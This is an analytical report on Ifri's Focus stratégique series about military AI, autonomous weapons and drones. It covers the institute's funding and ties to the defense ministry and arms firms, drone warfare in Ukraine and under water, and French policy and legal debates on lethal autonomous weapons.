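# Ifri's Focus stratégique studies on military AI, autonomous weapons and drones

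## What is Focus stratégique, and who writes and pays for it?

Focus stratégique is a numbered series of long studies on defense and security from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri in 1979 and still presides over it. Ifri began as an association and became a foundation of public utility, a protected legal status in France, in November 2022. Its Security Studies Center publishes the series, mostly in French with some issues in English. The series had reached no. 130 by November 2025, with nine issues dated that year.

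The studies are long. Laure de Rochegonde's *Deus ex machina* (2022), issue no. 110, on autonomy in weapons, includes summaries in French and English and reaches its conclusion on page 74. The editors state at the front of that issue that they aim to treat security as a whole, including its regional, global, technological, military, media and human aspects. The series alternates between general and more specialized studies, written by the Center's researchers and outside experts. In 2022 the editor in chief was Élie Tenenbaum and the deputy editor was Amélie Férey. Both hold other posts that are relevant later in this report.

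### The issues on AI, autonomy and drones

Focus stratégique is part of a wider category called Études de l'Ifri (Ifri Studies), which also includes work from teams that don't cover defense. Ifri publishes shorter texts as Notes (Ifri Papers), Briefings (Ifri Memos) or Éditoriaux, and also has a quarterly journal, *Politique étrangère*. Several of its best-known texts on military AI and drones are therefore not part of Focus stratégique. Thomas Radtka's 2024 text on drone swarms is listed as a Briefing in Ifri's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), and Vincent Tourret's June 2025 text on the mass use of drones is a Note. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde's February 2025 study of how to govern AI worldwide is an Ifri Study, but it came from the institute's technology center and has no Focus stratégique number.

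Jean-Christophe Noël's 2018 study of AI and de Rochegonde's 2022 study are about the new technology itself. Later issues in the series mostly cover drones as part of a larger question, such as who controls the sky or whether the tank has a future.

| No. | Date | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | October 2018 | Jean-Christophe Noël | Whether AI amounts to a military revolution |
| 110 | May 2022 | de Rochegonde | Growing autonomy in weapon systems |
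| 121 | November 2024 | Héloïse Fayet and Léo Péria-Peigné | Long-range strike |
| 122 | January 2025 | Adrien Gorremans, with Jean-Christophe Noël | Air superiority in high-intensity war |
| 129 | October 2025 | Élie Tenenbaum, with Jean-Baptiste Guyot and Guillaume Furgolle | Which military capabilities Europe could supply for itself |
| 130 | November 2025 | Léo Péria-Peigné | Whether the battle tank is obsolete |

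Military writers use "drone" broadly to mean any vehicle with no crew aboard, whether it flies, drives, sails or dives. A person may pilot it remotely, or software may do part of the work.

Writers on the subject describe how much a weapon does on its own by where a person stands relative to the decision loop, the steps from spotting a target to firing at it. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot use force until someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, it can act by itself while someone supervises and can stop it. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part in the decision.

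News reports can blur this distinction. In November 2020, media around the world reported that an Israeli "killer robot" had shot dead Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist they described as the father of Iran's nuclear program. De Rochegonde writes that the investigation found a human operator had remotely controlled the weapon, an automatic machine gun with some AI assistance.

### The authors and the officers beside them

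Noël, a former colonel in the French Air and Space Force, is an associate fellow at Ifri who works on air power and technology in war. Tenenbaum directs the Security Studies Center and specializes in irregular warfare, hybrid strategy and military intervention abroad, so his background for writing about drones is in the study of war rather than engineering.

De Roucy-Rochegonde, who signed the 2022 study as de Rochegonde, joined Ifri in 2019 from the consultancy Roland Berger. When the study appeared, she was also writing a doctorate in political science at Sciences Po and specialized in the regulation of autonomous weapons and in arms control talks. She has since become director of Ifri's technology center. Guillaume Furgolle is a serving naval commander whose specialties include command, undersea warfare and navigation in ice. He contributed to no. 129 and wrote no. 126, on how France protects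 its territory and population.

Furgolle belongs to the Defense Research Unit (Laboratoire de recherche sur la défense, or LRD), a team within the Center where civilian researchers and serving officers work in the same offices. Férey, the deputy editor in 2022, heads the unit. At the end of 2025 it had three military fellows, officers on a posting to do research, with one from each service: Louis-Marie Baille, an army colonel; Jean-Baptiste Guyot, an air force major; and Furgolle from the navy. Serving officers also wrote or co-wrote at least three of the nine issues of 2025. Gorremans, lead author of the study on air superiority, was a lieutenant colonel on the same kind of posting.

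Officers know things about maintenance, training and command that can't be learned from reading, and a study of drones would be poor without that knowledge. But a fellow who goes back to the navy after a couple of years has a career to think of, and is unlikely to argue in print that the navy has its priorities wrong. Ifri's *Rapport d'activité 2025* presents the "civil-military" team as a source of the Center's credibility. The team does give the Center credibility with the armed forces, but that doesn't make the Center independent of them.

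### How a study comes about

Some issues start with the Center's researchers or with an outside author. The 2022 study had a more formal origin, and its title page lists the Observatoire des conflits futurs (Observatory on Future Conflicts) as a partner. The Observatoire is a research contract lasting several years, which the defense ministry pays for and the staffs of the army, the navy and the air force steer. Ifri does the research with the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique (FRS), the other large French think tank on defense. The project's web page, Ifri's *Observatory on Future Conflicts*, lists Geo4i as a third partner and Tenenbaum and Philippe Gros of the FRS as joint heads. Péria-Peigné, who wrote the tank study, has since taken over the Observatoire at Ifri.

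According to that page, the researchers are to give the services an "independent insight" into how conflict will change up to 2035 and what this means for the structure of the forces. They are also to publish, hold seminars, bring junior researchers into the field, and recommend ways for the services to adapt their capabilities. The list includes both independence and usefulness to the client, but doesn't mention that the two could conflict.

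The ministry signed the latest version of the contract with the FRS, as lead partner, and Ifri on 23 December 2024, according to BOAMP's *Avis d’attribution de marché* (2025), a notice in France's official bulletin of public contracts. The contract runs for twelve months and renews automatically twice unless the ministry objects. Part of the price is fixed, and the rest depends on what further work the ministry orders, up to a ceiling of €1.125 million before tax. The notice lists the value of the award as €257,430. Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 30%, though the weighting can hardly have mattered because the ministry received only one bid.

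In November 2025 the same two institutes won another contract, worth €545,824 over three years, to run an education network on nuclear weapons policy. The *Avis d’attribution de marché* (2025) in BOAMP again records a single bid, as the natural competitors in this small market bid together. The notices could be a sign of capture, with a ministry and its favored institutes renewing their arrangement undisturbed, but they fit equally well with a ministry that has less hold over its researchers than it would like because it has nobody else to turn to.

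Tenenbaum directs the Center and, according to Ifri, jointly manages the contract. He also writes for the series and was its editor in chief when it published the Observatoire's study of autonomous weapons. Some overlap is unavoidable in a team this small, but it meant that the person best placed to send back a commissioned study for being too favorable to its client also answered to that client.

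### The money

Contracts are the smaller part of Ifri's income. Ifri reports that in 2025 more than 70% of its resources came from private contributions by companies and organizations, and the state adds a subsidy. Confrontations Europe (2026), in a paper calling for a fund to support European civil society, puts Ifri's annual budget at €8 million. It also says that SWP, a comparable German institute, receives €19 million from the Chancellery, 14 times what Ifri gets from the French prime minister's office. That implies a French subsidy of just under €1.4 million, or about 17% of Ifri's budget. These figures may be nearly ten years old, since the paper quotes them while discussing an official report from 2016. They are consistent with an older interview with one of Ifri's leaders, reposted by SNSPA, a university in Bucharest. The budget was then €6.6 million, with slightly under 20% coming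 from the prime minister.

Even if the Observatoire contract reached its ceiling and the FRS received nothing, Ifri would get €375,000 a year from it, less than 5% of its €8 million budget. Any influence the armed services have over these studies therefore doesn't come from the amount they pay.

Ifri's private donors include much of the French arms industry. Its list for 31 December 2025 includes Airbus, ArianeGroup, Arquus, MBDA, Naval Group, Nexter, Safran and Thales, together with GICAT, the trade association for makers of land armaments. The list also includes Google and two younger firms whose business is the subject of these studies. Helsing is a German company that makes military AI software and strike drones, and Comand AI is a French start-up that sells AI for military command and became a donor in 2025. An undated list on Ifri's website omits Helsing and Comand AI but includes KNDS,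 the Franco-German tank maker that owns Nexter.

The same list of donors includes the French space agency, the atomic energy commission, the city of Paris and the SGDSN, the prime minister's secretariat for defense and security, all of which are public bodies. If Ifri counts their gifts in the 70% of its income that it calls private, the public share is larger than the subsidy suggests.

Donors get access in return. In 2025 Ifri held 16 events for corporate donors only, including a December lunch where Férey and Tenenbaum discussed how to finance European defense. Companies also appear at the Center's ordinary seminars. In May 2025 a speaker from Comand AI, which sells products for command in networked war, joined Gorremans and an officer of the armed forces staff to discuss that subject. A month earlier, the head of the tank maker KNDS had spoken at Ifri alongside Péria-Peigné, whose study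 of whether the tank is obsolete came out seven months later. Think tanks everywhere do this, and a researcher who never met an arms manufacturer would write worse studies. But critics of these products are harder to find on the program than the companies that sell them.

### Safeguards

Ifri answers such worries with an ethics charter, which its board adopted in December 2018. Under the charter, the institute defends no particular interest or partisan cause, and seeks a balance among stakeholders and a plurality of opinions. The board must rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on Ifri's independence. A three-member committee oversees ethics, though one member, Dominique David, advises Ifri's president. In the interview that SNSPA reposted, the Ifri leader also said that no company may supply more than 5% of the budget. On this account, the state's grant works like a foundation's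 endowment and saves the institute from having to become a consultant or lobbyist.

A cap of that kind protects against a single overbearing donor, but much less against a dozen donors with a shared interest. Arms companies plainly share an interest in France spending more on advanced weapons. Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that investigates large companies, complains that no rule obliges think tanks to disclose their financial links with business. Ifri does publish its donors' names, but not how much each gives, so a reader cannot tell a token membership from a large gift.

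The 2022 study carries a disclaimer that the author alone is responsible for its opinions, a few lines below a notice that the three service staffs steer the program behind it. Both statements can be true. The contract notices and the charter give no reason to think that a general or a donor rewrote any of the text, and de Rochegonde spends a good part of her summary on legal and ethical doubts that an arms company would not have asked for.

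The more serious worry is about which questions get studied. A program set up to advise the services on their capabilities will study how France should acquire autonomous functions, and how fast, but is much less likely to study whether France would be safer without them. Férey's 2025 study of the rules that bind European armies (no. 125) assumes from its subtitle onward that defense should be regulated "without disarming" it. The charter also allows some of Ifri's work to stay confidential, so the ministry may have read more on these subjects than the public has.

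## What do the studies conclude about drones in the air, on land and under water?

Five years before Noël's study of AI, Taillat (2013) asked in *Drones-tueurs et éliminations ciblées* (Focus stratégique no. 47) how the United States had come to spend a decade using drones to kill members of Al-Qaeda and its affiliates in countries where it had no declared war. Stéphane Taillat, a historian at the Saint-Cyr military academy, took his strike counts from the New America Foundation, an American think tank that had recorded 49 strikes in Pakistan and Yemen under George W. Bush and 388 under Barack Obama up to July 2013.

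Taillat looks at the people who ordered the drone strikes. Most writers at the time were debating whether the strikes worked, but he doubts that anyone had the data to tell. The United States had tested armed drones in the late 1990s and first killed an Al-Qaeda suspect with one in November 2002, but it carried out only about ten strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2007. The technology alone therefore can't explain the later surge. Taillat attributes it mainly to rivalry among the American agencies in charge of counterterrorism, and to presidents who wanted an effective tool that would do them little political damage. He concludes that the drone campaign is a lesser evil, provided one accepts its aim of preventing attacks on the United States. This condition matters because he also thinks the strikes in Pakistan hit people with only loose ties to Al-Qaeda and may have strengthened the insurgency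 there.

Taillat notes that armed drones at the time couldn't operate where anyone threatened them in the air, a weakness that was easy to overlook in Yemen.

### In the air

Two later issues deal with air forces that expect an enemy to shoot back. In *Human Machine Teaming and the Future of Air Operations*, no. 106, Raphaël Briant (2021) considers how aircrews and increasingly autonomous machines should share the work. He expects AI to move slowly from being a tool to something closer to a crew member, with uses that range from logistics and flight assistants to swarms. He favors the "centaur" approach, in which a human and a machine together achieve more than either could separately. Working with a machine becomes more complicated as it gets more autonomous, so he wants engineers to design these systems around the human from the start. His main French example is the Franco-German-Spanish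 future combat aircraft.

Gorremans (2025) examines control of the sky in high-intensity war in *L'avenir de la supériorité aérienne*, no. 122, written with Noël's participation. The war in Ukraine has since supplied plenty of evidence on that subject, but Ifri's fullest treatment of it in 2025 appeared outside the series, in the June Ifri Paper *Design, Destroy, Dominate*. There, Tourret (2025) argues that the mass use of drones in Ukraine amounts to a military revolution. Vincent Tourret was then a doctoral student in Montreal, and Ifri now lists him as head of the Observatoire des conflits futurs, a post Péria-Peigné held before him.

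According to Tourret, drones have taken over much of what army helicopters and aircraft used to do, such as scouting deep behind the front and attacking supply lines. Cheap long-range drones and decoys wear down air defenses, and drones hunt other drones close to the ground. He describes drones as a kit that adds precision to the weapons an army already has, and doesn't claim that they replace an air force. He wants Europeans to use them against enemy air defenses, partly so that their existing aircraft can do more. He documents that drones can make the lowest layer of the sky dangerous for everybody, but gives no case in which they have kept enemy jets out of the sky above it.

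### Tourret's case for a revolution

Tourret thinks a military revolution requires new weapons and tactics to come together with changes in how armies organize and, more importantly, in how they think about war and winning it. Because armies reflect the societies behind them, he also expects a revolution to involve changes in how a country produces its weapons and mobilizes its people. His models are the motorization and mechanization of the last century.

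His best-known evidence concerns the share of losses caused by drones. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones were used more intensively than in any other war before 2022, they caused around 45% of losses in armored vehicles, artillery and air defense systems. In Ukraine by 2025, they accounted for an estimated 60 to 70% of all losses. The share has probably risen, but these figures don't show by how much, because the first covers only heavy equipment and the second covers every category.

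Tourret's production figures are stronger evidence. Ukraine made about 1.5 million drones in 2024, and by early 2025 its forces were receiving about 200,000 a month. They need that many because drones are lost quickly. Even models meant for reuse, such as the Russian Orlan-10 and the Chinese Mavic, last about five days on average. Both armies therefore treat drones more like ammunition than aircraft.

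Supply on this scale needed a new kind of industry, and Tourret describes how it works in Ukraine:

- Incubators, some public and some run by volunteers, take problems reported from the front and develop quick solutions.
- Manufacturers then produce in quantity, with a guaranteed profit margin of 25% on each drone delivered.
- Workshops near the front, often run by the soldiers themselves, change radios and warheads to suit the enemy's latest defenses.

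A credit system rewards the best-performing units, which have been able to spend their credits on new equipment since May 2025. Russia relies more on its established arms companies. It is ahead in long-range drones, with up to 444 Shaheds a month in 2024, but Tourret judged it behind in small drones used at close range.

Ukraine set up a separate drone branch in 2024, and Tourret expected Russia to follow in 2025. He also argues that commanders now surprise the enemy through innovation rather than maneuver. That claim is harder to test, though it fits the constant cycle of new drones and new jamming. But a few years of improvisation by two exhausted armies may not have settled how states expect to win wars.

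Tourret writes that Ukraine and then Russia turned to drones because their artillery and intelligence were too slow and too scarce. An army with plenty of shells and aircraft might therefore need drones less. Tourret answers that drones now do more than make up for those shortages, because they form part of a system that continuously finds and strikes targets. He may be right, but the war in Ukraine cannot show how such a system would perform against a well-supplied enemy with control of the air.

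The comparison with mechanization is also awkward, because tanks and trucks eventually restored the mobility that armies had lost in the trenches of the First World War, while drones in Ukraine have so far mostly restricted it. Tourret reports that troops have given up armored vehicles and scattered to survive, that large attacks have become prohibitively difficult, and that infantry often advances slowly in small groups. A revolution can favor the defender, but in that case mechanization is a poor guide to what comes next.

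### On land

Ground robots face a harder environment than aerial drones because they have to cross mud, ditches and rubble that an aircraft flies over.

The war gave armies a reason to put up with those problems, because any movement close to the front can be fatal. Tourret found that by mid-2025 both sides were increasingly using ground and aerial drones to carry ammunition and supplies over the last stretch to their soldiers. A robot that gets stuck on the way costs the army money but doesn't put a driver's life at risk.

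In April 2026 President Zelensky made a much bolder claim, that robotic systems alone had won an engagement. If so, ground robots can now do much more than carry supplies. But as a wartime leader he had good reason to advertise Ukrainian technology, and one engagement doesn't show that robots can hold ground for weeks. People could also still have been operating the robots remotely from several kilometers away. Commander Guillaume Furgolle, in a study for the series three months earlier, wrote that many of the drones in Ukraine were still remotely piloted, operated or supervised.

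*Mapping the MilTech War: Eight Lessons from Ukraine's Battlefield* (no. 132, February 2026) is devoted to the war and was written by Bohdan Kostiuk, Daryna-Maryna Patiuk, Anastasiya Shapochkina and Tenenbaum.

### Under water

Furgolle (2026), in *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, no. 131, concludes that a drone revolution like the one in the air might happen at sea, but not soon. He bases much of his reasoning on the physics of seawater.

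Water absorbs light and radio waves. Very low frequency radio reaches a few tens of meters down, and still lower frequencies go deeper, but both need antennas from several kilometers to several thousand kilometers long, which no small drone can carry. A submerged drone therefore can't use satellite navigation or an ordinary radio link to a pilot.

That leaves sound, which travels well through water at low frequencies but bends because temperature, pressure and salinity vary with depth, often unevenly. An acoustic link also carries little data, so a drone that finds an object by sonar and classifies it on board can send little more than a short text message with the result.

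An underwater drone navigates by combining several methods. Inertial sensors track its movements, Doppler sonar measures its speed, and acoustic beacons on the seabed can give it a position. It can also compare the terrain below with a stored map. These maps take specialized ships a long time to make, and states treat them as sensitive military data. A navy that wants to send autonomous drones outside its home waters may therefore have to survey those waters first or persuade an ally to share its maps.

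Underwater drones need a strong hull to withstand the pressure, and salt water corrodes metal and conducts electricity. Water resistance also slows them, so most cruise at 5 to 10 knots to save their batteries. Small drones are poorly equipped to use sonar. Active sonar, which sends out a pulse and detects the echo, uses a lot of battery power. Passive sonar only picks up sound, but it works mainly at low frequencies and needs a long towed antenna.

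An operator can steer an underwater drone through a cable or by sound, but a cable limits where it can go, and sound carries few instructions over a limited distance. Distant missions therefore call for autonomy, but the same conditions make it harder to achieve than in the air. Furgolle writes that most underwater drones are still remotely operated or supervised, and that even the more advanced ones largely follow a program. Better AI would help them recognize objects and choose routes, but it wouldn't make radio work underwater or increase battery capacity.

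#### Missions, sizes and prices

In 2004 the US Navy listed nine possible missions for underwater drones, from mapping the ocean to urgent strikes. More than twenty years later, their main military uses are still surveillance and dealing with mines. Drones suit these jobs well. For example, a drone can search for mines along a planned route, at low speed and without continuous communication, and it spares a diver the risk.

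Other missions require a bigger drone, since size determines how much energy and equipment it can carry. Furgolle uses the American classification:

| Class | Weight | Launched from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Up to 50 kg | Ship or boat | REMUS 100 |
| Light | Around 250 kg | Ship | REMUS 600 |
| Heavy | Around 1.5 tons | Ship or pier | Bluefin-21 |
| Large | 10 tons or more | Pier or specialized ship | Orca |

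State programs increasingly favor the largest class of underwater drones. Britain's Excalibur weighs 19 tons, and one Chinese model is more than 40 meters long. But the cranes on ordinary warships can lift only 1 or 2 tons, and Furgolle considers 12 meters a realistic maximum length for a drone that a navy wants to move quickly to where it is needed. The largest drones have the endurance for distant missions, but they must set out from a port or a special ship and travel at the speed of a bicycle.

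Price is the other obstacle to mass use. A commercial underwater glider, which moves by changing its buoyancy, costs a few thousand euros, while the military version costs around €250,000. Furgolle puts Ukraine's Magura V5, an explosive surface boat, at €250,000 to €500,000, and the Shahed at €100,000. A navy could still decide to treat underwater drones as expendable, but a medium-sized navy couldn't afford to lose them nearly as fast as Ukraine loses aerial drones.

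Navies also risk having their underwater drones captured. In 2016, China seized an American one in front of the US vessel operating it and returned it a few days later. Furgolle thinks the Chinese program probably learned a good deal from it in that time. Devices for recovering or destroying a lost drone would reduce the risk but raise the price.

Furgolle underestimates how many sensors underwater surveillance would need. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is developing submarine-hunting drones and sonar nodes that a navy could drop on the seabed at short notice. Each node might detect a submarine moving at 15 knots from about 20 nautical miles away. Furgolle calculates that around 25 nodes would fully cover a square 200 nautical miles on each side. But 25 circles of that radius can cover at most 79% of the square, even if none overlap. Covering all of it would take at least 39 nodes,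 and the US Navy plans to buy only about 50. A submarine moving at 5 knots is also quieter, so the real number would be higher. This correction strengthens his point that such a system depends on buying sensors cheaply and in large numbers.

#### What could change naval war

Furgolle doesn't find most of the new underwater weapons revolutionary. He treats an attack drone fired from a submarine as an improved torpedo, which a fleet can counter largely with its existing tactics.

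Furgolle is more worried about armed drones that can lie in wait underwater. Navies now defend themselves against torpedoes by hunting the submarines that carry them. If an enemy could leave armed drones lying silently across an area, there would be no submarine to hunt, and merchant ships would be at risk along with warships. The danger would be greatest near the coast, where background noise makes detection harder. Ports may already face this threat, as Furgolle believes a submerged drone probably carried out Ukraine's attack on a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk on 15 December 2025. Missile submarines in the open ocean are much safer for now, because a drone would first have to find one.

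Ifri (2025) gave a similar warning in a text on the maritime economy. It argued that Houthi and Ukrainian attacks at sea follow fairly familiar patterns and that navies can adapt to them quickly at reasonable cost. Underwater robots may be the harder challenge, since hostile actors can take advantage of the water's opacity.

#### Why the revolution would be in the organization

Furgolle expects any revolution to be in how naval forces are structured, because a drone alone is of little use to a navy. Someone has to plan its missions, interpret its data and repair it, often on a ship that already has a minimal crew. It also needs launching gear and a network to relay its messages. Most of the new manufacturers focus on production, and nobody has yet set up the spare parts supply and repair teams needed to keep a fleet of these drones working far from home.

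Navies also have to decide what the drones are for. A drone can carry out a separate task and report when it returns, or work with the fleet and contribute in real time, which requires far better communications. The choices so far reflect each country's problems. The US Navy's 2022 plan is for 350 large crewed ships and 150 large uncrewed vessels by 2045, with the crewed ships still at the center. Germany is short of sailors and wants six large underwater drones alongside six to nine submarines. Britain lacks ships to watch for Russian submarines in the North Atlantic, so it plans a wide network of drones there. In the first phase, a company will operate the underwater drones as a paid service and the Royal Navy will analyze the data.

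Admiral Gilday, then head of the US Navy, said in 2022 that the changes needed for the hybrid fleet would take at least twenty years. A warship takes forty to fifty years from development to retirement, whereas a drone lasts about fifteen. A navy that cuts ships to pay for drones could need a decade or two to recover an ability it gave up by mistake. Ifri's *Y a-t-il un pilote dans la flotte* (May 2026), on autonomous systems in naval forces, also puts doctrine first, recommending that Western navies work out where autonomy gives them an advantage and then fit it into a mixed fleet.

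Furgolle concludes that underwater autonomy doesn't yet cast doubt on the need for crewed vessels. As evidence, he notes that Australia and Brazil are starting to build nuclear submarines and that Japan and South Korea may follow. But these decisions show only that navies believe in submarines, and navies have been wrong before about ships they favored. The conclusion also suits Furgolle's employer, the French Navy, whose staff he thanks for its support. His arguments from physics and cost don't depend on what navies believe or prefer, and they are much better reasons to accept his conclusion.

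### Do Furgolle and Tourret disagree?

Tourret and Furgolle agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Tourret warns Europeans against focusing on the drone itself and neglecting the industry, software and people behind it, and Furgolle says much the same about navies. Both would look for a revolution in how forces organize. They differ mainly because Tourret is describing Ukraine's battlefields and Furgolle the sea.

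The drones Tourret describes depend on constant communication. Soldiers guide them by radio or through fiber-optic cable, satellite links carry the data, and Ukraine's Delta software combines it into a common picture. Seawater prevents this constant communication, so most of the system would not work under water. It is also harder to learn from losses there. A Ukrainian unit that loses its drones within days quickly finds out what the enemy has changed, and a workshop can modify the next batch. When a €250,000 underwater drone fails to return, its operators may not find out why.

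Even on the surface, naval drones depend heavily on geography. FMES (2024), a French foundation for strategic studies, attributed their success against the Russian fleet partly to Russia's poor self-defense and partly to fighting in an enclosed sea small enough for the drones' range. It quoted Admiral Vaujour, the head of the French Navy, as saying that the same success would not have been so easy in the middle of the Atlantic.

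Tourret and Furgolle disagree about how far and how fast the use of drones will spread. Tourret presents their spread as a general principle, like mechanization, and in June 2025 he saw Russia and Ukraine entering "a frantic race toward fully automated warfare." Seven months later Furgolle described military autonomy, in Ukraine as well as at sea, as still embryonic. Both could be right about 2025, since the two countries could have been racing toward full automation while still far from it. But Tourret's principle suggests that cheap, expendable drones will eventually take over at sea, whereas Furgolle expects most underwater drones to remain reusable machines that need repair. If the price of a military underwater drone fell toward that of a Shahed, Furgolle's case against mass use would be much weaker, although the problem of communication would remain.

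## What do the studies advise France to do about autonomous weapons?

In her 2022 study, no. 110, de Rochegonde wants France to become the best "fast follower" in autonomous weapons, meaning the country that builds autonomous functions and AI into its weapons fastest and most effectively after the United States, China and Russia. She does not expect France to lead, but she warns that it will lose ground strategically, technologically and industrially if it does not become the best fast follower.

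She makes three main military arguments for autonomous machines. They can do dangerous work and add mass to armies that have lost soldiers. They can react in time when a salvo of fast missiles and drones could destroy a country's defenses within tens of minutes. They can also keep operating when jamming cuts the link to an operator. She is more skeptical about cost, because trials have shown that maintenance is expensive, though armies save a lot on training.

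The argument about jamming has held up best. Three French senators, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), report in *La guerre des drones* that jamming on parts of the Ukrainian front blocks almost all radio and satellite navigation, so drones there need more and more autonomy.

De Rochegonde proposes four lines of effort:

- **Research:** work more closely with universities and private companies, and keep the most promising French firms in France.
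- **Training and doctrine:** prepare the forces to work with these machines.
- **Trust:** give soldiers and the public confidence in the machines.
- **Industry:** build a genuinely European supply chain.

The third partly conflicts with her own findings. She warns that people who don't understand a system may trust it too much and stop checking it, so building confidence is only worthwhile where tests have shown the system to be reliable.

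### The programs behind the advice

De Rochegonde relies on a handful of French programs, and progress on them has been uneven.

The future combat air system (SCAF), a project of France, Germany and Spain, would fly a crewed fighter alongside drones. Its main companies, Dassault and Airbus, quarrelled in 2025 over who would control the fighter. In July 2026 the senators urged France to start work immediately on drones that accompany a fighter, to stay in the international competition. They added that a shortage of funds had delayed a separate French stealth combat drone.

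France and Germany plan to replace the Leclerc and the Leopard 2 with the future tank (MGCS), a group of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The companies involved didn't set up a joint firm to run the project until 2025, and the armies don't expect the first vehicles before about 2040.

The mine-clearing system (SLAM-F) uses surface and underwater drones to keep sailors out of minefields. This more modest aim suits what underwater drones can already do. The senators list SLAM-F among the few large programs that were to receive nearly 90% of the drone money in France's original military budget for 2024 to 2030.

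Vulcain, the army's long-term plan for robotic units, also has a horizon of about 2040. Pendragon, an experimental combat unit of aerial drones and ground robots, is planned for 2027. The senators consider Pendragon necessary but too small.

SCAF and MGCS also show how two parts of the advice can conflict. Sharing a program with Germany helps build a European industry, but France then can't move faster than its partners.

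### What the Senate found

The senators conclude that France isn't ready for a war of robots. Ukraine uses about 15,000 drones a day, while the French forces have a few thousand in total. France also had few defenses against drones at the end of 2024: 31 counter-drone systems, 150 jamming guns, three naval systems and eight SAMP-T air defense systems.

The original budget set aside €5 billion for drones (1.25% of the total), and a later revision raised this to €8.4 billion (1.92%). The senators contrast these shares with the 80% of Russian losses they attribute to drones. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a cheap weapon can cause most of the losses with a small share of the budget.

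Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech*, report that Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025 for just over $2.6 billion, or less than $600 each. France's revised budget averages €1.2 billion a year, which would buy about two million drones at that price. French factories couldn't match Ukrainian prices, and France wouldn't want to stockpile two million drones. But the figures suggest that what France buys is at least as much of a problem as how much it spends. France was also slow to spend the money, using only 28% of the planned amount between 2024 and 2026.

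A fast-follower strategy works when the leader's advantage lasts long enough to be worth copying. The senators estimate that an enemy now takes six weeks on average to counter a new drone technology, so a country that needs years to buy a drone could end up copying something that stopped working long before. None of de Rochegonde's four lines of effort is about buying faster or in quantity, although the series had devoted no. 105 to mass in the French forces a year earlier.

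France has made more progress on research. It published a defense AI strategy in March 2024 and soon afterwards created AMIAD, the defense ministry's AI agency. The armed forces have had a sovereign supercomputer, Asgard, since September 2025. AMIAD divides military AI into office and management tools, systems that help people make decisions, and AI on board vehicles and sensors. On-board AI matters most for autonomous weapons and is the hardest to install, because a small drone has little computing power or energy to spare and can easily overheat.

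The senators agree with de Rochegonde that France needs more autonomy, closer work with private companies and better training. Like Tourret, they worry about buying equipment without a wider plan, and they describe French efforts as a collection of technological building blocks with no clear overall vision.

The senators' remedies go further than de Rochegonde's. They want drones, robots and AI to become the backbone of France's conventional forces, and a program of at least €1 billion to connect command, cloud computing, satellites and robots. They also call for new test centers and layered defenses against drones. De Rochegonde set out to show that autonomy would not solve all the French forces' problems, and Furgolle, in a study of underwater drones, still puts crewed ships at the center of the fleet. The senators have a good case for buying more drones, but their evidence comes mostly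 from a land war, which is a weak basis for reorganizing the navy.

### What France rejects and what it accepts

France rejects lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA in French), which select and attack targets without sufficient human involvement, but accepts lethal weapon systems integrating autonomy (SALIA), which stay under human command. According to a report from EGE, a Paris school of economic warfare, the Defense Ethics Committee's 2021 opinion consolidated this position and set strict conditions for SALIA.

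The line between the two depends on what counts as human command. Officers told de Rochegonde that commanders would always choose and approve the targets. Once they had authorized an attack, the weapon could choose among targets, but only within a group that people had already fixed.

The senators' version is looser because it counts an operator as "on the loop" just for setting the conditions for the weapon's autonomy in advance, whereas the usual meaning requires live supervision. As proof that SALIA already exist, they cite "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can redirect after launch. But with many of these missiles, a person picks the target before firing, so they aren't a precedent for a drone that is given a description of a target and an area to search, and then finds the target itself.

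#### The tests in law

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies three main tests to an attack:

- **Distinction:** the attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- **Precaution:** the attacker must check the target, take feasible steps to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

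A machine may recognize a tank fairly reliably, but a pickup truck is harder because it can carry fighters one day and a family the next. Proportionality requires judging how many civilian deaths a particular military gain could justify, which no sensor can measure. The duty of precaution continues after launch, so it is harder to meet if nobody can call the weapon back.

The objection from dignity is different, because better technology would not remove it. Even if a machine passed all three tests, it would kill people without anyone having considered them as human beings. An artillery crew also kills people it has never seen, so the objection can't rest on distance alone. The objection is stronger against weapons that pick out individual people from sensor data.

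De Rochegonde acknowledges doubts about all of these points, and her technical chapter gives good reasons for them. In 2022, researchers couldn't prove that deep learning software, which learns patterns from large amounts of data, would always behave as specified. She describes a "cliff effect", where a slight change in the situation suddenly makes a system's behavior much worse. She also reports that experts considered learning during a mission too uncertain for a weapon's critical functions.

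But in her introduction, she presents regulation largely as a threat to innovation. She cites a 2019 agreement that barred the European Defence Fund from paying for autonomous weapons, and worries that diplomats who don't understand the technology will hold back research.

Her main reassurance is that no commander would accept losing control of the machine. Officers may want to keep control, but her own case for autonomy relies on situations where they may not have the choice, such as a jammed radio link or an attack too fast for people to follow. By September 2026 she was less reassuring, warning in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (De Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) that people could quickly lose control of whole areas of military operations.

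### The case for a ban, and the reply

For campaigners, the main problem is responsibility. La Grande Conversation's *Tuer sans décider* (2026) argues that an autonomous weapon can kill people whom nobody decided to kill. On this view, patient legal work wouldn't close the gap in responsibility, because it comes from handing the decision to something that nobody fully controls. Deterrence would also suffer, because the criminal law of war relies on a fear of trial that a program can't feel.

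In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that autonomous weapons are already in use and that their users probably won't know exactly who or what the weapons will strike. It wants states to prohibit those that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to regulate the rest. The ICRC also argues that the risks will be much harder to control once armies have deployed the weapons widely.

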